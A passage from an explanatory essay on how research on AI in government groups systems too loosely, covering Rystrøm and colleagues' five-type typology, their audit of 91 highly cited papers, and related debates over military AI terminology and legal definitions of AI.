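- Participation: can citizens and their representatives see how the system reaches decisions?
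- Procedural justice: can officials explain a decision well enough for the person affected to contest it?
- Human rights: does the system treat people without discrimination?
- Quality of governance: does the agency have the skills and resources to run the system well?
- Responsibility: does an identifiable person or body answer for the result?

A classification is too coarse if it groups systems that differ on these questions. For example, a legal risk tier may include both a program that predicts crime and one that helps a hospital decide which patients to treat first, though the two differ in how bias gets into them, how well anyone can explain their outputs, and who is accountable for mistakes. Sorting systems by their role in a decision can also be too coarse. A system that "suggests" may give an official a single risk score or several paragraphs of argument, and the paragraphs may be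 much more persuasive.

A classification can also be too fine. A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees, while a support vector machine finds a boundary between groups of cases, but an official who has to interpret the output is in much the same position with either one. Separating them wouldn't help readers judge how widely a finding applies, though the distinction could be essential to an engineer choosing a method. Under this rule, a change that stops auditors from inspecting a system's logic puts it in a new class, while one that only makes it more accurate doesn't.

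### Five types of system

Rystrøm and colleagues derive five types from the rule. To classify a system, one goes down the table and stops before the first question answered "no".

| Type | Question that separates it from the type above | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | – | Florida's ACCESS, which applies written rules about who can get benefits |
| Glass-box | Does the system learn its rules from data? | A logistic regression in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores the risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 |
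| Black-box | Is the learned logic too complex for experts to inspect in a meaningful way? | Amazon's abandoned program for screening résumés |
| General-purpose | Did developers train the model for a general objective before anyone adapted it to this task? | New York City's MyCity chatbot for business owners |
| Agentic | Does the system act on its own initiative and interact with its environment over time? | The planned version of Estonia's Bürokratt, which would coordinate the systems of several government agencies |

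Each boundary changes what officials and citizens can do. Auditors can read the rules of a hand-coded or glass-box system, but they have to test a black box's behaviour and infer the rest. An agency usually trains a black-box system on its own data, whereas an outside company normally trains a general-purpose model and may not disclose the data. Checking each output afterwards is no longer enough for an agentic system, so someone has to be able to monitor it and intervene while it runs.

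The benefit scorer from the discussion of the AI Act is a glass-box system, whether or not it legally counts as AI. An official can read its weights and tell the claimant that each change of address added 1.2 to her score. With one move instead of two, her estimated probability of fraud would have been 27% instead of 55%, and her payments would have continued. If the agency replaced the regression with a neural network, the official could still rerun the program with one move and report the result. But nobody could read off a rule that holds for all claimants, so it would be harder to check whether the program treats them fairly.

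Hand-written rules can also be unfair. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that refuses benefits to anyone who has been out of work for more than six months. The rule doesn't mention sex, but it may exclude women who took maternity leave. The claim that AI discriminates because it learns from biased data therefore covers only one way these systems can discriminate.

The typology works less well outside government offices. Rystrøm and colleagues treat agentic systems as a subset of general-purpose ones, because developers usually build agents on top of general-purpose models. Yet they also list autonomous vehicles as agentic. If a car's networks were trained only to drive, the answer to the question about general training would be "no", so the typology would class the car as a black-box system however independently it acts. It would class AlphaGo the same way. Inspectability is also a matter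 of degree, since experts may not understand a regression with thousands of variables.

### Checking the 91 papers

Rystrøm and colleagues selected the eight most-cited papers for each year from public administration journals and another eight from digital government journals. They removed papers that only used AI as a research method or didn't really study it, which left 91. They broke each paper into short statements of its main claims and sorted these into reasons for doing the study, descriptions of what it examined, and conclusions. A language model drafted the statements, then a person read the whole paper, corrected the draft and made all the judgements.

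Comparing these statements revealed three kinds of imprecision:

| Imprecision | Meaning | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | The paper gives too little information to place the system it studies in one of the five types | 50 (55%) |
| Mischaracterisation | The paper motivates its work with a different type of system from the one it studies, and the difference matters | 28 (31%) |
| Overgeneralisation | The paper draws a conclusion about more types of system than its evidence supports, and the difference matters | 37 (41%) |

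A paper can have more than one of these problems. Among the papers that specified a type of AI, the most common types were black-box systems (19 papers) and general-purpose systems (11). None studied an agentic system. The rates of imprecision did not change significantly over the seven years.

The word "chatbot" can leave the system unspecified because four different kinds of system could appear in the same chat window. Suppose a resident asks a council's chatbot whether she can get a tax discount. A hand-coded chatbot takes her through fixed choices to an answer an official wrote. A chatbot with a learned classifier predicts which stored question she means, so it may give her a correct answer to a different question. A language model composes a new answer that no official has seen, as New York's chatbot did when it wrongly told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips. An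 agent might go on to apply for the discount in her name.

Rystrøm and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Aoki on public trust in government chatbots. Aoki described the chatbots as "narrow AI" but did not establish whether they followed fixed choices or used a learned classifier. Someone deciding in 2026 whether residents will trust a chatbot built on a language model can't tell how similar it is to the ones in the experiment. Even a product's name may not be enough to identify the type of system. Bürokratt began as a hand-coded chatbot, and its developers have been adding a language model, so a finding about Bürokratt also needs a date.

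The common advice that a government needs large amounts of high-quality data to train AI is an overgeneralisation. It is true of an agency that builds its own black-box model to predict which families need help. An agency that buys access to a language model doesn't need its own training data, though it should still test the model on local cases. Similarly, a 2019 article by Wirtz and colleagues presented opacity, biased training data and autonomous learning as challenges of AI in general, but its table of applications included rule-based systems, which don't learn from data.

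Mischaracterisation is less obvious because each part of a paper can be accurate by itself. According to Rystrøm and colleagues, Gesk and Leyer gave the opacity and undocumented rules of black-box systems as the reason for their 2022 study of public attitudes. But they described a generic system to participants, and it had neither feature. The results may be a good guide to what people think of "AI" in public services, but they don't show how people react to opacity.

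Some papers avoid these problems without much technical detail. In a 2023 experiment, Wang and colleagues compared decisions based on written rules with decisions based on patterns in data, and specified which was which, so readers can still work out how the results might apply to newer systems. In a 2025 paper, some of the same researchers dropped the distinction and drew conclusions about "algorithmic" decisions in general.

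### How reliable the percentages are

The method could have biased the percentages in either direction. A second coder reviewed all 148 flags that counted against a paper and overturned 20. The second coder could not add flags, so problems that the first coder missed stayed out of the results. Rystrøm and colleagues therefore call their figures conservative. However, the second coder knew that a colleague had already found a problem, which may have made it easier to agree.

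Other choices raise the rates. A paper counts as overgeneralised if even one of its conclusions is flagged. If a paper draws five conclusions and each has an independent 10% chance of going too far, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%, which happens to equal the reported rate. So the reported rate doesn't show that 41% of the conclusions in these papers were too broad. Coders also had instructions to be "aggressive" about marking systems as underspecified, even when they could make a plausible guess at the type.

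The rule for underspecification is unclear. According to the main text, a paper is underspecified if any of its descriptions of what it studied is too vague, but according to an appendix, all of them must be. The two rules could give different totals for papers that studied several systems. Also, 33 of the 91 papers were literature reviews or conceptual work, many of which had no particular system to describe. For those, the coders used the paper's main examples or its general account of AI. A vague definition in a review is a fault, but a different one from not saying which system an experiment used.

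Rystrøm and colleagues did not measure how often two people independently coding the same paper would agree, because they thought coding enough papers twice would take too much work. This matters most for mischaracterisation and overgeneralisation, since coders had to judge whether each mismatch was serious enough to count. Underspecification is easier to check, because a reader can look for the missing information.

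Even if a fifth of the underspecification flags were wrong, 40 papers would remain, or 44% of the sample. The problem therefore seems common in influential research on AI in government, though the exact percentages are less certain. The sample can't show how common it is in medicine, economics or computer science. Choosing papers by citations also favours older work, which may partly explain why none of the papers studied agents.

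### "Stop Saying 'AI'"

The same problem affects arguments about weapons and intelligence. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, survey military uses of AI that range from selecting targets to answering emails, and argue that a criticism of one system often doesn't apply to another. Two of their examples both help analysts process intelligence:

- Clearview AI's system recognizes faces. The company says it has collected 10 billion images, including 2 billion from Russian social media, and has offered the system to Ukraine. Likely uses include identifying the dead and screening people at checkpoints.
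- Primer's system analyses intercepted audio. According to the company, it filters out music and other noise, translates Russian speech into English and summarizes it.

Wood and colleagues worry about false matches in Clearview's system, bias related to people's appearance, and whether the company could legally collect the images. Primer's system doesn't process faces, but it might flag a harmless local expression as suspicious if its training didn't cover the dialect. Evidence that face recognition is equally accurate for all ethnic groups therefore wouldn't help anyone decide whether to trust a translation of a radio conversation.

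Both systems, however, may do worse with people whose faces or speech are poorly represented in their training data. A rule requiring developers to test a system on the kinds of people it will be used on would make sense for both, without mentioning either technology. The tests would have to be quite different, so the evidence that a system satisfies the rule must be specific to that kind of system.

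Wood and colleagues recommend replacing "AI" with terms such as "large language model" and "computer vision system". These terms are an improvement, but some of their own examples need more detail. They see few problems with GAMECHANGER, a tool built for the US Department of Defense that uses a language model mainly to find policy documents. They have serious concerns about errors and security with Ask Sage, which uses language models to draft text and carry out office tasks. Calling both "large language models" would hide this important difference. The published version of the article also asks writers to specify whether a system advises, recommends or carries out a decision.

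More specific words can also cause confusion. In *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare*, Annett, Bitterman and Giordano (2026) warn that discussions of unmanned vehicles mix up "automatic", "remote" and "autonomous". A person steers a remote-controlled drone throughout its flight, so its safety record is weak evidence about a drone that chooses its own route.

### When a general term is justified

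In a February 2026 preprint, Wood and colleagues wrote that people should "at no point" discuss or try to regulate AI as such. The version published in May says only that they shouldn't "in general". It accepts that law and governance may need a broad term to set a regulation's scope, and that "AI" may be useful for this even if imperfect.

The choice of definition still affects which systems count as AI. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, surveyed experts and reviewed policy documents, and found that AI researchers preferred definitions based on what systems do technically, while policymakers compared systems with human thinking and behaviour. The technical definitions covered more of the technology already in use, and the human comparisons were better suited to hypothetical future systems. A law that defines AI by human-like thinking could easily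 miss a logistic regression used to stop someone's benefits.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, are much more pessimistic about general laws. They point out that posters at anti-AI protests show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use, so it is hard to tell what the protesters want to stop. They separate three problems with the term: people use it for different things, they disagree about what makes something AI, and the things they call AI may not form a single kind of technology. If they don't, Luccioni and LaCroix argue, policy meant to govern "AI" will "systematically (and necessarily) fail".

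"Necessarily" is too strong. A law can define a term for its own purposes without assuming that everything it covers has a common nature. Food law, for example, covers oysters, salt and baby formula, and adds stricter rules for the foods that need them. The AI Act similarly defines AI broadly and bases most duties on use. Its definition is unclear in borderline cases, which is a reason to improve it but doesn't make the whole law unworkable. The objection is much more convincing against a policy that imposes the same duties on everything called AI.

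A general term is also appropriate when the reason for a claim applies to every system the term covers. Rystrøm and colleagues allowed for this with a category they called "justifiably generic". They also gave conclusions about governance more leeway than conclusions about technology. For instance, involving citizens in a system's design might lead to more ethical results whether the system follows written rules or acts as an agent, but "AI is opaque" is true of only some types of system.

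One of their examples of a justified general claim is doubtful. They say that claims about AI's lack of transparency may hold for all systems that learn from data, but they define glass-box systems as ones that learn from data and that experts can inspect. The claim is more plausible if it is about what the public can see, since a claimant can't check a regression's weights unless the agency publishes them.

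Finally, researchers sometimes study the word "AI" itself. The 91 papers included 21 vignette experiments, in which participants read a short description of a situation and say how they would react. If researchers want to know what people assume when an agency tells them it uses "AI-based software", adding technical details would defeat the purpose. They can report how people responded to that phrase, but they would need another study to find out how people respond to a particular system after using it.
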